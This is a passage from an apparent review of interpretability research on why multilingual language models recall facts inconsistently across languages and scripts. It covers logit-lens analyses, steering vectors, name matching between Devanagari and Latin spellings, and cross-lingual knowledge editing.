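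These models have no weights in common, yet their hidden states are similar enough for one model to use another's. Similar hidden states across languages in a multilingual model therefore can't show that it stores a fact only once. It might have learned that Paris is the capital of France separately from English and German text, and still represent the fact similarly in both languages. In *The Same but Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that English and Chinese models also used the same internal circuit for the same grammatical process.

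Learning a second language can also change how a model represents concepts in the first. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 40 models with 310 million parameters, some on English alone and others on English plus one of eight languages. They aligned pairs of models using 3,000 common English words, then tested 1,000 other English concepts on 50 scales, measuring, for example, where "wedding dress" fell between red and white.

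Even two models trained only on English will differ somewhat if they start from different random weights. Mukherjee's team therefore subtracted this ordinary variation:

shift = (difference between bilingual and English-only models) − (average difference between English-only models)

The shift was positive in all 32 comparisons and was largest, on average, in the middle layers, where other studies find the most sharing. It remained when the two models were trained on the same amount of English or for the same number of steps. Its direction depended on the second language, so a concept could move toward red with one language and toward white with another.

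If a model kept its languages separate, learning Chinese would probably change its English concepts very little. But the second language may not be the only cause of the shifts. When the amount of English was equal, the bilingual model had twice as much training overall, and when total training was equal, it had half as much English. The team also trained only one model for each bilingual condition and did not test whether the shifts affected what the models wrote.

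### From shared concepts to shared facts

The patching and steering experiments are strong evidence that languages share ordinary concepts inside a model, but much weaker evidence that they share obscure facts. Dumas's team used only very simple concepts. Words such as "cloud" and "small" appear in similar contexts in every widely spoken language, so a model has many chances to learn matching representations of them. But it may have seen a little-known person's name only a few times, all in one language.

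Of these experiments, the one on capital cities comes closest to testing facts. Schut and colleagues blended a model's hidden states for "the capital of Canada" in English and Dutch, and accuracy generally stayed between the model's accuracy in English and its accuracy in Dutch. The model evidently represents the fact similarly in both languages, but it could have learned such a well-known fact separately in each.

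Sun, Huang and colleagues, in *Bridging the Language Gap*, ask whether models lack the facts they fail to give in other languages or have them but can't access them. Either could be true of a model that shares concepts across languages. For example, a model could represent "organisation", "founded" and "1992" the same way in Hindi and Hebrew but have no link from the Hebrew spelling of Kreeda Bharti to the year it was founded.

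## Where a fact is lost between question and answer

A model that shares concepts across languages can still lose a fact between reading the question and writing the answer. Liu and colleagues suggest that it might fail to connect the question to the shared concept space, or fail to turn the result into the right words of the target language. In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) break this process into smaller stages to try to find where most errors arise.

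### One question in Japanese

In the Japanese version of "The main religion practiced in Thailand is", the next word should be *bukkyō*, or Buddhism. Lu's team studied questions like this in Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers.

The model first has to recognise the subject. In the early layers, the hidden states for the name "Thailand" take in information about the country. Researchers used the logit lens, which shows the word a middle layer would predict, and found that about 13% of subject tokens turned into English along the way. But the lens is unreliable in early layers, so this stage is the least understood.

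The model predicts the next word from the hidden state of the last token, so information about Thailand and about religion has to reach that token. Attention heads, the parts of a layer that copy information between tokens, carry it there. Lu's team found that blocking this copying made the model's answers worse, most of all when they blocked it in layers 10 to 20, and the pattern was much the same in English and in other languages. By layer 16, the lens often shows the English word "religion" at the last token, even when the question is in Japanese. It showed the right relation word for 43% of the English prompts and 33% of those in other languages.

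Over the next few layers, "Buddhism" replaces "religion". A few attention heads are especially important for this, and they differ between kinds of fact. When the team switched off the five heads that were most important in English for each kind, the model lost many of the answers it had got right in other languages, so recall in different languages evidently relies on some of the same heads. Switching them off had almost no effect on the model's wrong answers, which suggests that it hadn't used those heads to produce them.

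In layers 22 to 27, the model converts "Buddhism" into *bukkyō*, which overtakes the English word only at the very end.

### Counting the errors

Lu and colleagues used 477 facts of ten kinds, such as countries' currencies, the instruments musicians play and the universities people attended. OpenAI's o1 model proposed the facts and wrote the prompts in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish, and the researchers checked them. The paper counts each language version separately, which gives 2,862 facts.

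The model answered only 21.3% of the 2,385 non-English prompts correctly. For 21.7% of the errors, the lens showed the correct English answer at layer 21, so the model apparently found the answer but failed to convert it into the prompt's language. The team attribute the other 78.3% of errors, where the lens did not show the correct English answer at that layer, to a failure of recall.

This division is less clear than it looks, because it depends on which layer the researchers read.

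| Layer | Share of errors with the correct English answer |
|---|---|
| 20 | 12% |
| 21 | 22% |
| 22 | 25% |
| 24 | 23% |
| 26 | 51% |
| 27 | 43% |

The figures may also be too high, because the team counted a token as correct if it was any part of the answer. Taken literally, this rule would count "a" as correct for "mammal".

The lens can also miss a fact that the model has recalled. For 123 of the model's 508 correct answers, the lens didn't show the correct English answer at layer 21. The model may have reached these answers without going through English, or the English word may have appeared at another layer. So the absence of "Buddhism" at layer 21 doesn't prove that the model failed to retrieve the fact.

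### Two vectors that recover answers

When Lu's team asked the model directly to translate the English answers, it got 56.1% right. Its neurons behaved differently in this task than when it converted an answer it had just recalled, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 between the two. The team infers that the model has a good way of translating but doesn't fully use it during recall.

To encourage the model to use it, they computed a translation vector:

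translation vector = average hidden state on translation prompts − average hidden state on recall prompts

Subtracting an average of (1, 3) from an average of (4, 1) would give the vector (3, −2). The team averaged over all languages and all ten kinds of fact, then added the vector to the last token's hidden state at layer 21. With this change, the model correctly converted 67.7% of its correct English answers, up from 39.6%.

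Chinese accounts for much of this rise. Without the vector, the model had the correct English answer for about 45 Chinese test questions but converted none of them into Chinese. With it, the model converted 67% of its correct English answers. The average for the other languages rises from 49% to 68%. The improvement was nearly as large when the team excluded answers that are the same in English and the target language, so shared spelling doesn't explain it.

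The recall vector is meant to correct the earlier failure. To build it, the team gave the model prompts with five solved examples, such as five countries and their religions, followed by a sixth country. They averaged the last token's hidden state at layer 3 across all prompt types and languages. When the model then answered a question without examples, they added twice this average to its hidden state at layer 3.

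The two vectors together raised accuracy by an average of 19 points. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from the paper's detailed results, in which the five languages other than English gained slightly more, an average of 21 points.

| Language | No vector | Translation vector | Recall vector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 2.4 | 24.7 | 36.3 | 41.8 |
| Japanese | 6.5 | 19.5 | 31.5 | 33.9 |
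| Korean | 10.5 | 24.2 | 29.0 | 29.0 |
| French | 46.4 | 47.2 | 46.0 | 48.4 |
| Spanish | 36.2 | 41.2 | 54.0 | 52.8 |
| English | 61.3 | 58.9 | 72.2 | 63.7 |

The translation vector and the recall vector seem to fix much of the same problem. Across the five languages, the translation vector alone added 11 points and the recall vector alone added 19. Together they added only 21, rather than the roughly 30 expected if they repaired separate failures. The recall vector alone also raised conversion to 61%, and adding the translation vector didn't change that figure.

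Part of that problem may be unrelated to language, since the recall vector also raised accuracy in English by 11 points. The vectors may mainly give the model a clearer cue to answer.

The prompts were unfinished sentences. In Chinese, Japanese and Korean, the words for "The official language of Canada is" also begin the question "What is the official language of Canada?", because the word for "what" comes after them. A model could reasonably continue with "what". English, French and Spanish prompts don't have this ambiguity because those languages normally put the question word first. Lu's team report that before they added the translation vector, the lens often showed nonsense such as "WHAT", but that word makes sense as a continuation in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The ambiguity could explain why those three languages initially scored so low and why they gained the most.

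Some prompts had other faults. "Elephant is biologically classified as a" needs a noun to complete it, but the Japanese and Korean versions are already complete sentences that mean "Elephants are biologically classified". Only a tenth of the facts are about animals, so this fault can't explain much of the gap.

### Errors at the switch of language

In Wang and colleagues' account, the error comes later: Llama 2 and BLOOM usually retrieve the fact, then go wrong when they switch to the output language.

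They built KLAR, the set of 2,619 facts that Liu's team also used, from the questions of Qi's team. They removed relations with several correct answers, such as which country borders another, and rewrote the questions so that the answer comes last. About half of the facts concern official languages, capitals or continents. Every prompt is a full question followed by "The answer is:", so the model is unlikely to misunderstand the task.

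To find out when each part of a fact appears, Wang's team compared hidden states for three kinds of question pair in different languages. For example, they could compare the English question about the capital of Canada with a Chinese question about:

- the capital of Canada
- the capital of Spain
- the official language of Spain

In the early layers of Llama 2 7B, all three pairs were about equally similar. Around layer 9, the pair with different relations became less similar, so by then the hidden states contained the relation. From layer 12, the pair with different countries also became less similar, which suggests that the model had begun to retrieve the answer. The two versions of the same question stayed similar until layer 28 of 32, when the model began to switch to the output language.

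The team then examined questions that a model got right in English but wrong in another language. On average, the correct answer rose in the ranking in the middle layers, much as it did when the model was right, but a wrong word in the target language overtook it in the final layers. For example, when the team asked in Chinese for the capital of West Germany, the correct English answer ranked first in the middle layers, but the final answer was wrong.

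Wang's team don't count how many errors follow this pattern, and the average doesn't show it. The average would rise in the middle layers even if the correct answer reached the top in only a fifth of the errors and climbed slightly in the rest.

They tested their explanation by skipping the last two layers of Llama 2. In place of these layers they used a linear function, which multiplies the hidden state h by a table of numbers W and adds a fixed list of numbers b:

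final hidden state ≈ Wh + b

They estimated W and b separately for each language, using 25 questions of each kind that the model had answered correctly. The function should therefore capture how the model normally converts an answer, without the errors it makes in particular cases. This linear shortcut raised Llama 2's average accuracy from 71.5% to 76.1%. For BLOOM-560M, where it replaced the last three layers, accuracy rose from 43.2% to 51.7%.

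The gains are weak evidence for a fault in the language switch, because English improved too. Llama 2 gained 3.7 points in English and an average of 4.7 in the other languages. BLOOM gained 11.4 points in English, more than in any other language. The team also tuned the shortcut for each language to maximise accuracy, which may account for part of the improvement.

### Why the two studies disagree

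One reason for the disagreement is that Wang's team looked only at errors on facts that the model knew in English, while Lu's team included every error. Llama 3.2 3B missed about 39% of the facts even in English. If it also missed all of these in the other languages, they would account for about half of its errors there, and excluding them would raise the proportion with the correct English answer at layer 21 from 22% to about 43%. This is the most that the choice of cases could contribute, so it can explain only part of the disagreement.

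The prompts probably matter as well. Llama 2 answered 63% of the KLAR questions correctly in Japanese and 54% in Chinese, while the newer but smaller Llama 3.2 completed only 6.5% and 2.4% of the unfinished sentences correctly. Wang's team also marked the full answer, because a wrong answer can begin with the right token. For example, BLOOM answered "South America" in Chinese when the correct answer was "Antarctica", which starts with the same token. Lu's team expected the answer as the next token, so a model that started with a comma or the word for "what" may have been marked wrong even if it would have gone on to give the right answer.

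But the prompts can't be the whole explanation, because when Lu's team also tried their two vectors on KLAR, accuracy rose in 11 of 12 languages, including by 36.5 points in Japanese and 29.5 in Chinese. The vectors also helped Qwen 2.5 3B in most languages, though its accuracy fell in Dutch and Vietnamese.

The models may differ too. Llama 2's training text was mostly English, which makes its English stage unusually easy to see. In BLOOM, the middle layers favoured a mixture of English, French, Spanish and other languages written in the Latin alphabet, so it is harder to follow how a middle-layer answer becomes the final one.

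### Larger models and the English route

The stages may also change as models grow. Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025) tested three sizes each of Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5, from 2 to 32 billion parameters, in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (first released as *Understanding Cross-Lingual Inconsistency in Large Language Models*). The multiple-choice tests covered reading, general knowledge and common sense, so recall was only part of the task.

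At every fourth layer, they used the lens to compare the probability of the answer choices in the question's language with the probability of the same choices in English:

log ratio = log(probability in the question's language / probability in English)

A negative log ratio means that the hidden state is closer to English. For example, probabilities of 0.02 and 0.08 give a log ratio of −1.4. The log ratio was negative in the middle layers of the smaller Gemma models and the smallest Qwen, but positive from layer 22 onward in Gemma 2 27B.

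Languages with a higher ratio usually had lower accuracy and benefited less from the model's knowledge in other languages. This relationship was generally weaker in the largest models. Lim and colleagues conclude that larger models leave the shared space more often but still retrieve facts across languages better, perhaps because they have the capacity to store and find information in each language separately.

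The ratio is an imperfect measure of this. The prompt lists the answer choices in the question's language, not English, so a model that is good at repeating text will favour that language. The team also averaged the probabilities of an answer's tokens, giving the model the preceding tokens each time. Models often split words in low-resource languages into many tokens, and the later pieces of a word are easy to predict, which could raise the ratio for the languages a model knows least well.

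A model can also move away from English and stay in the shared space, as BLOOM shows, and Anthropic's larger model shared more features between languages than its smaller one did. Lim's team have some other evidence for separation, since hidden states grouped more tightly by language in Gemma 2 27B than in the 9B model. But their plot keeps only the largest differences between hidden states, and two states could differ most in language while still sharing much of their content.

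The team also added a steering vector that pushed hidden states toward English. This made small models more accurate and more consistent with their English answers. In Qwen 2.5 32B, it improved consistency on two of the tests but could lower accuracy. The English stage that Lu's team describe may therefore be more typical of small models. If so, the lack of an English answer in a large model's middle layers would be even weaker evidence that the model had not found the fact.

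### Facts that the vectors recover

Lu and colleagues use the same vectors for every question, so the vectors can't contain the fact that Thailand is mainly Buddhist. If the model answers *bukkyō* only with these vectors, then either its weights already linked Thailand to Buddhism or it guessed.

Most of the recovered answers were probably already stored in the model, because guessing can hardly explain an increase from 2% to 42% in Chinese over ten kinds of fact, including currencies and universities. Some may still be guesses, since some kinds of question have few likely answers. A vector that led the model to name a common religion, or to call every animal a mammal, would raise its accuracy without helping it recall anything.

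This favours the view that models have the facts but retrieve them unreliably, though it doesn't show that the model stores each fact only once. The attention-head experiment is better evidence of sharing, because the same heads mattered in English and in the other languages. But the heads that retrieve a fact may not be where the model stores it.

Even with both vectors, the model scored only 41% in the other languages, against 64% in English, and the answers it still missed are harder to interpret. Five solved examples in the prompt worked better than the vectors, so the model must have stored some of these answers. For others, the model may have no link from the Japanese question to the fact. This is plausible because *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) finds that whether a model learns a fact depends mainly on how often it appears in the training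 text, and that transfer between languages is limited, mostly to relations that involve named entities.

The logit lens adds to the uncertainty because it can only detect facts in a form close to the model's output words. Hidden states can contain more than that, as Ahmad's team found with a probe for Arabic claims. The lens may also exaggerate the role of English. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) suggests that the English signal in the middle layers is partly a default to English and other large languages written in the Latin alphabet. If so, "Buddhism" at layer 21 might reflect the model's default language rather than a step it needs for recall.

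More recent work supports the idea of a late failure but doesn't establish how common it is. Von Rad and colleagues describe a model in which the English form of the correct answer ranked high in the later layers while the target-language form stayed low. After training for consistency, the target-language form ranked above the English one in both examples they show.

*Adversarial Concept Search* (2026), which also uses KLAR, points to a possible cause. A model represents English facts on a topic along certain directions in its hidden states, and these can overlap with the directions it uses for another language. Models tended to be less accurate in that language on topics with more overlap, though the strength of the relationship varied. This overlap could mean that switching language disturbs the model's representation of the fact.

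Small models' mistakes on easy questions may not be a good guide to how current models fail. Bandarkar and colleagues note that as models have improved, inconsistency has moved to new tasks and rarer facts rather than diminished. A leading model is unlikely to get Thailand's main religion wrong in Japanese. It is more likely to get a rarer fact wrong, such as the founding year of Kreeda Bharti. Because that name is so obscure, the model may fail at the first stage, before it has an answer to convert.

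## The same name in two scripts

Suppose a model has stored the founding year of Kreeda Bharti under the Hindi spelling. To answer in Hebrew, it first has to link the Hebrew spelling to the same organisation. It might fail because that spelling was rare in its training data, because it splits the name into many small tokens, or because it learned both spellings without linking them.

### Translating names

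Liu and colleagues used a translation task to test how well models connect names across languages. They gave each model three names with their translations and had it translate a fourth, for example the United Kingdom's Japanese name into English. The test covered the subjects and objects of all 2,619 facts, in both directions, for every pair of the 17 languages. The twelve models were versions of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo with 1 to 13 billion parameters.

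The better a model translated names between two languages, the more consistently it answered questions in them. Across the 136 language pairs, the correlation between translation accuracy and consistency was above 0.7 for subjects and above 0.5 for objects.

This doesn't show that failing to connect names causes inconsistency. A model trained on little Hebrew will be bad at translating Hebrew names and bad at recalling facts in Hebrew, even if neither problem causes the other. The influence could also run the other way, since a model that has learned the same facts about a person in two languages can use them to match the names.

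The results for individual facts are also less clear than the correlation. When a model could translate neither the subject nor the object in either direction, it answered correctly in both languages less than 10% of the time. But the better models could usually translate at least one of the names. Gemma 3 12B failed to answer correctly in both languages in about 127,000 of 356,000 cases, and it was unable to translate either name in only about 1,000 of those. By this test, unconnected names explain less than 1% of its failures. The test is lenient, though, because one translated name is enough to pass. A model that can translate "Asia" passes even if it doesn't recognise the mountain or city in the question.

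Liu's team then added the English name in brackets after the subject in the prompt, so that a Japanese question about France also contained the word "France". Because nothing else in the prompt changes, this is better evidence about cause than the correlation. The table gives averages over all the languages, with consistency measured by the Jaccard index.

| Model | Accuracy, original prompt | Accuracy, English name added | Consistency, original prompt | Consistency, English name added |
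|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 51% | 58% | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73% | 76% | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% | 76% | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3 8B | 65% | 69% | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 43% | 56% | 0.39 | 0.55 |

The gains were especially large in non-Latin scripts, and OLMo 2 13B, which was trained mainly on English, gained the most. As with the answers that Lu's vectors recovered, the models probably already stored the extra facts but couldn't retrieve them from the local spelling. But the change doesn't teach a model that the two names refer to the same thing, since it can use "France" and ignore the Japanese name. Most errors also remained, with Gemma 3 12B still wrong 24% of the time, down from 27%.

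### Foreign names in English sentences

Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025), in *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, kept everything in the sentence in English except the name. For example, they gave a model "Paris is the capital of" with "Paris" written in Arabic or Tamil. They did this with 52 languages and used the RankC measure to compare the model's top answers with its answers to the all-English sentence. They did not check whether the answers were correct.

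Names in a non-Latin script usually changed the answers more than names in Latin script. In XLM-R, an older Meta model, and in two small Llama 3 models, script mattered more than language family or region. Part of this effect comes from the test itself. "Paris" is spelled the same in English, French and German, so using the French or German name leaves the sentence unchanged and can't change the answers.

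Ai's team also tested whether splitting names into many tokens caused the inconsistency. XLM-V is similar to XLM-R but has a vocabulary of about 900,000 tokens instead of 250,000, so it can keep more names whole. It was only slightly more consistent. Training XLM-R to match words with their translations, or on text that mixes languages, improved consistency much more, especially for names in non-Latin scripts. This suggests that missing links between names matter more than how many tokens a name is split into, at least in these old models.

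### Two names for one person

*Same Entity, Different Script* (Gopal, Pravin and colleagues, 2026) gave models two names and asked whether they belong to the same person. One pair is Subhas Chandra Bose, a leader of the Indian independence movement, and Netaji, the title by which many Indians know him. The model answers yes or no, so it never has to write a name in an unfamiliar script.

The team took 601 such pairs from Wikidata, each with both names in the Latin alphabet and in Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi. They also made a false pair for each person, almost always using someone with the same occupation. For example, they paired Lady Gaga with Reese Witherspoon. They asked the models each question in three wordings and swapped the letters that stood for "yes" and "no", so a preference for one letter would cancel out. The table shows the percentage of true pairs that each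 model accepted.

| Model and language of the question | Both names in Devanagari | First Devanagari, second Latin | First Latin, second Devanagari | Both names in Latin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, Marathi | 8.5 | 29.4 | 35.0 | 35.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, English | 28.2 | 61.3 | 66.0 | 56.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B, Marathi | 14.3 | 40.0 | 46.1 | 40.1 |
| Sarvam-M 24B, Marathi | 75.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 82.0 |

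Qwen rejected nearly all the false pairs in every script, so its errors were mostly true pairs that it also rejected. It did much better when one of the names was in Latin script, and on English questions it did better with mixed scripts than with two Latin names. This is hard to explain if the model stores a separate record of people for each script, because pairs that cross scripts should then be the hardest to match.

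Sarvam-M is a version of Mistral Small with further training on Indian languages. Its gap between scripts was 7 points, compared with 26 for Mistral. But Sarvam-M was also much more likely to say yes. With both names in Devanagari, it rejected only 66% of the false pairs, while Mistral rejected 99%. The two models also come from slightly different releases of Mistral Small, so the further training may not explain the whole difference.

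### Tokens and spellings

Qwen splits a name into an average of 16.5 tokens in Devanagari and 5.7 in Latin script. Names with a larger difference in token count tended to benefit more from the switch to Latin script, but the correlation was only 0.15.

Gopal's team tested this explanation more directly by converting the Devanagari names into Latin letters with five automatic methods. This cut the average to between 7.7 and 10.4 tokens but didn't reliably improve accuracy. On held-out Marathi questions, accuracy over true and false pairs together was 52% to 55% with the converted names, compared with 54% for the Devanagari names and 71% for the usual Latin spellings.

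The automatic methods produce odd spellings, such as "jorja iliyata" for George Eliot, and they matched the usual spelling for less than 5% of names. A familiar spelling therefore seems to matter more than the alphabet or the number of tokens. On these questions, adding the usual Latin spellings in brackets, much as Liu's team did, raised Qwen's acceptance of true pairs from 6.5% to 21.9%, while adding automatic spellings raised it only to 10.8%.

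But familiarity may not be the whole explanation. Indian names should be more common than foreign ones in Devanagari text, yet Qwen accepted about the same share of true pairs for Indian people (9.4%) as for foreigners (8.3%). This comparison is weak if the Indian people on the list are less famous.

Latin letters aren't generally easier for models either. *VakyArth* (2026) tests understanding of everyday language in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. On its multiple-choice questions, models averaged 76.5% in the native scripts and 70.6% in Latin letters, though the difference varied greatly between models and languages.

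Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*. They looked for neurons and features that respond mainly to one language, first using text in its native script and then the same text in Latin letters. The two sets overlapped little, with a Jaccard index usually below 0.3, and the set for romanised text barely overlapped with the English one. The pattern held in models with 8 and 9 billion parameters that could translate romanised text fairly well. The team conclude that models process different scripts in separate spaces. However, they chose only language-specific units, which would leave out most units that represent the same meaning in every language.

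*The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues, 2026) compared whole hidden states and found more sharing. In Llama 3.1 8B, the hidden states for Hindi and Arabic sentences in native and Latin script became clearly separate only in the later layers. Adding a steering vector switched the script of the model's output while mostly preserving its meaning. Replacing the output of just five attention heads could also make the model write Hindi in Devanagari instead of Latin letters. For ordinary sentences, then, the later layers seem to partly determine which script the model writes in. Rare names may be different, because the model has had fewer chances to learn that the two spellings mean the same thing.

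### A threshold in the wrong place

Gopal's team repeated the test in Malayalam, a South Indian language with its own script, using the names of 374 of the same people. With both names in Malayalam script, Qwen accepted only 5.3% of true pairs. About three quarters of the Malayalam spellings were converted automatically and then checked by a speaker, so some may be rare in real text.

Qwen's scores separate true pairs from false ones much better than its answers do. It answers "yes" when its score for "yes" is higher than its score for "no", so the threshold for the difference ("yes" minus "no") is zero. The researchers measured how often this difference is higher for a true pair than for a false one, as Ahmad's team did with claims. In Malayalam the result was 0.925, where guessing would give 0.5.

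For example, suppose three true pairs have differences of −1, −2 and −4, and three false pairs have −3, −5 and −6. The model rejects all six. But the true pair has the higher difference in eight of the nine comparisons between a true pair and a false one, so the ranking score is 0.89. Adding 2.5 to every difference would make the model accept two of the three true pairs and still reject every false one, without changing the ranking score.

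The next table compares acceptance of true pairs with the ranking score for the same 374 people. The questions are in Malayalam or Marathi.

| Scripts of the two names | Accepted, Malayalam test | Ranking score, Malayalam test | Accepted, Devanagari test | Ranking score, Devanagari test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both native | 5.3% | 0.925 | 10.4% | 0.935 |
| Native, Latin | 33.5% | 0.941 | 33.2% | 0.960 |
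| Latin, native | 38.1% | 0.964 | 37.8% | 0.970 |
| Both Latin | 48.8% | 0.990 | 41.0% | 0.981 |

The team added a constant to Qwen's score differences to see how much a better threshold would help. They chose the constant on one set of Devanagari pairs and tested it on 120 others. With Marathi questions, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on true and false pairs) rose from 52.5% to 87.9%. With the constant added, Qwen accepted 81% of the true pairs and 5% of the false ones.

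A probe fitted to the hidden states at the second name reached 93.3%. The constant therefore recovered 35.4 of the 40.8 points between the model's answers and the probe's, or 87%. The team fitted the probe only on pairs in Latin script and tested it on Devanagari, so the information it uses must have a similar form in both scripts.

### Knowledge or similar spelling

A simple program that compared only the spelling of the two Devanagari names also reached 93.3%, because most of the true pairs are longer and shorter versions of the same name. The probe's success therefore doesn't prove that Qwen encodes who these people are.

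When Gopal's team chose false pairs with more similar names, the spelling program's score fell to 79.6%, while a probe at the question mark still reached 90.8%. The hidden states therefore contain information that these simple spelling measures don't capture, though it could still be a subtler spelling pattern or information about which names are familiar.

Pairs such as Bose and Netaji are a better test of knowledge because their spelling doesn't help. Only 18 of the 120 held-out true pairs had names that differed this much or nearly this much, and the probe recognised 39% of them. Qwen may really lack the link between these names in Devanagari. Its behaviour suggests the same. Across all 601 pairs, the gap between scripts was largest for the least similar names, at 31 points, compared with 21 for the most similar.

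### Patching the second name

To find where the script makes a difference, the team selected true pairs that Qwen rejected in Devanagari but accepted when at least one name was in Latin script. They then patched hidden states from a Latin-script run into the Devanagari run.

Replacing the hidden states at the first name had almost no effect. Replacing them at the second name made "yes" considerably more likely, with most of the effect in layers 12 to 17 of 28. This makes sense because the hidden states at each token depend only on the text up to that point, so the model can't compare the names until it reaches the second one. When the team replaced the states at both names and the question mark throughout these layers, Qwen accepted 50% of the held-out pairs in Marathi, 60% in Hindi and 71% in English, and it still rejected every false pair.

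These figures come from only 12 to 24 pairs per language, and part of the effect may be a general push toward "yes", since hidden states from a different person's names also helped. The right person's states worked clearly better for Marathi questions, but not for Hindi or English ones. The pattern also appeared, more weakly, with invented people, about whom Qwen can't have stored any facts. These layers are therefore probably where Qwen compares the names, whether or not it also retrieves stored facts about the person there.

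A steering vector had a similar effect. The team averaged the change in the hidden state at the second name when either name switched to Latin script, then added this average in layers 12 to 17. For Marathi questions, Qwen's acceptance of true pairs rose from 6.5% to 33.5%, and it still rejected 98.5% of the false ones. But the overall ranking score barely changed, and adding a constant small enough to keep false acceptances equally rare worked nearly as well, raising acceptance of true pairs to 31.2%. The vector also raised acceptance of pairs in Latin script from 34.0% to 62.9%. It mostly made the model more likely to say yes, and the gap between the scripts did not narrow. For English questions, the gap did narrow, from 25 points to 17.

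### How much of the gap is the threshold?

The 87% figure explains why Qwen does badly in Devanagari, but not why it does worse there than in Latin script. Qwen also rejects most true pairs in Latin script, so its threshold is too high in both scripts.

The ranking scores allow a rough estimate of what would happen if each script had its own best threshold. Suppose the score differences for true and false pairs follow two bell curves of equal width. Then:

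best balanced accuracy = Φ(z / √2), where Φ(z) = ranking score

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For the 120 held-out Marathi questions, the ranking score was 0.952, from which the formula gives a best balanced accuracy of 88.0%. The constant achieved 87.9%, so the assumption seems reasonable. The table applies the same formula to the 374 people tested in both native scripts.

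| Native script | Gap from Latin, Qwen's own threshold | Gap from Latin, best threshold for each script |
|---|---|---|
| Malayalam | 22 points | 10 points |
| Devanagari | 15 points | 7 points |

By this estimate, the threshold accounts for about half of the script effect. The other half comes from Qwen being worse at telling true pairs from false ones in the native scripts. Missing information doesn't explain all of that half, since the probe found more information in the Devanagari hidden states than the model used in its answers. The names whose spelling gives no clue are the most likely cases of missing information, but there are too few of them to say how much they contribute.

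The estimate applies only to yes-or-no questions put to one 7-billion-parameter model. An open question, such as when Kreeda Bharti was founded, has no threshold for saying yes, so only the part of the effect that comes from telling names apart is likely to carry over. That part could contribute to the "script barrier" that Zhao's team proposed. But even this test doesn't isolate script, because Qwen probably also saw the Latin spellings most often in training.

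## Editing a fact in one language and testing it in another

Knowledge editing makes a small change to a model's weights so that it replaces one part of a fact, for example saying that Marie Curie discovered krypton instead of radium. Developers mainly want to use it to correct outdated facts without retraining, but it can also test whether languages share stored facts. An edit made in English should change the Chinese answer if the model uses the same stored fact for both languages, but not if it stores a separate copy for each.

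### How an edit works

The best-known editing methods, ROME and MEMIT, treat part of a layer as a memory. At the end of the subject's name, this part multiplies a list of numbers, the key, by a table of weights, W. The result is another list, the value, which helps determine the answer. To edit a fact, the method computes a value that would produce the new answer, then changes W so that the same key yields that value. ROME changes one layer and MEMIT changes several.

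In the simplest case, if k is the key and r is the difference between the new value and the old one:

change in W = r kᵀ / (k · k)

The Chinese form of the name has its own key, k′. The edit changes the value for that key by:

r × (k′ · k) / (k · k)

Suppose the English key is (1, 0). If the Chinese key is also (1, 0), the whole change applies to the Chinese question. If the Chinese key is (0.6, 0.8), 60% of the change applies, and if the key is (0, 1), none of it does. The real formulas add terms that protect the model's other facts, but the principle is the same.

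An edit therefore carries over to another language only if the subject's names in the two languages have similar keys in the edited layers. A model could share the fact across languages without meeting this condition, because it could connect the two names in a later layer and look up the fact there.

### Edits in thirteen languages

Ifergan and colleagues built a dataset called CLIKE, with about 35,000 Wikidata facts in 13 languages and three wordings of each kind of fact. They tested 7-billion-parameter versions of BLOOM, Qwen, Llama 2 and Mistral. In each language, they chose 500 facts that the model knew and replaced each answer with a false one of the same kind, such as the wrong city of birth. They then measured how far the edits spread:

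sharing rate = edits that produce the false answer in the second language / edits that succeed in the first

In all four models, sharing rates were highest between languages with the same script. Between languages with different scripts, BLOOM had the highest average rate, at only 8.4%, even though it recalled 36% of one language's facts in the other.

The table gives more detail for Mistral with MEMIT. "Known" is the percentage of facts carried over from the first language to the second, and "edited" is the sharing rate. Where the two languages are the same, the figures are averages over different wordings.

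| Second language | From English: known | From English: edited | From Russian: known | From Russian: edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80 | 57 | 70 | 31 |
| French | 50 | 40 | 52 | 28 |
| Russian | 18 | 15 | 65 | 51 |
| Bulgarian | 14 | 18 | 30 | 41 |
| Hindi | 10 | 3 | 23 | 5 |
| Chinese | 8 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Arabic | 8 | 1 | 7 | 1 |

Some of the low sharing rates are weak evidence about how models store facts. Mistral answered correctly in Chinese for only 8% of the facts it got right in English, so for most of them the edit had no correct Chinese answer to change. English edits carried over to Russian only 15% of the time, but that is close to the 18% of facts the model got right in both languages.

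The high rates are also hard to interpret. Russian edits appeared in Bulgarian for 41% of facts, although Mistral knew only 30% of its Russian facts in Bulgarian. Some of these edits must have replaced Bulgarian answers that were already wrong, so they can't have changed a correct fact that both languages used. The sharing rate also partly measures shared spelling, because Russian and Bulgarian spell many names the same way, which would give them similar keys, and may spell the false answer the same way too.

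The best evidence for separate storage comes from Chinese, Japanese, Hebrew and Arabic. Across the twelve pairs of these languages, counting each direction separately, Mistral could recall an average of 55% of one language's facts in the other, but only about 2% of edits spread to the other language. Even within the same language, edits carried over to other wordings only 37% of the time. But if edits had spread between languages at that rate for every fact Mistral could recall in both, about 20% of them would have spread.

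Further training in a language helped. The sharing rate from Hebrew to English was 2% in Mistral and 10% in a version trained on more Hebrew. That 10% is not far below the share of its Hebrew facts that the model knew in English, which was only 13%.

### Chinese and English edits

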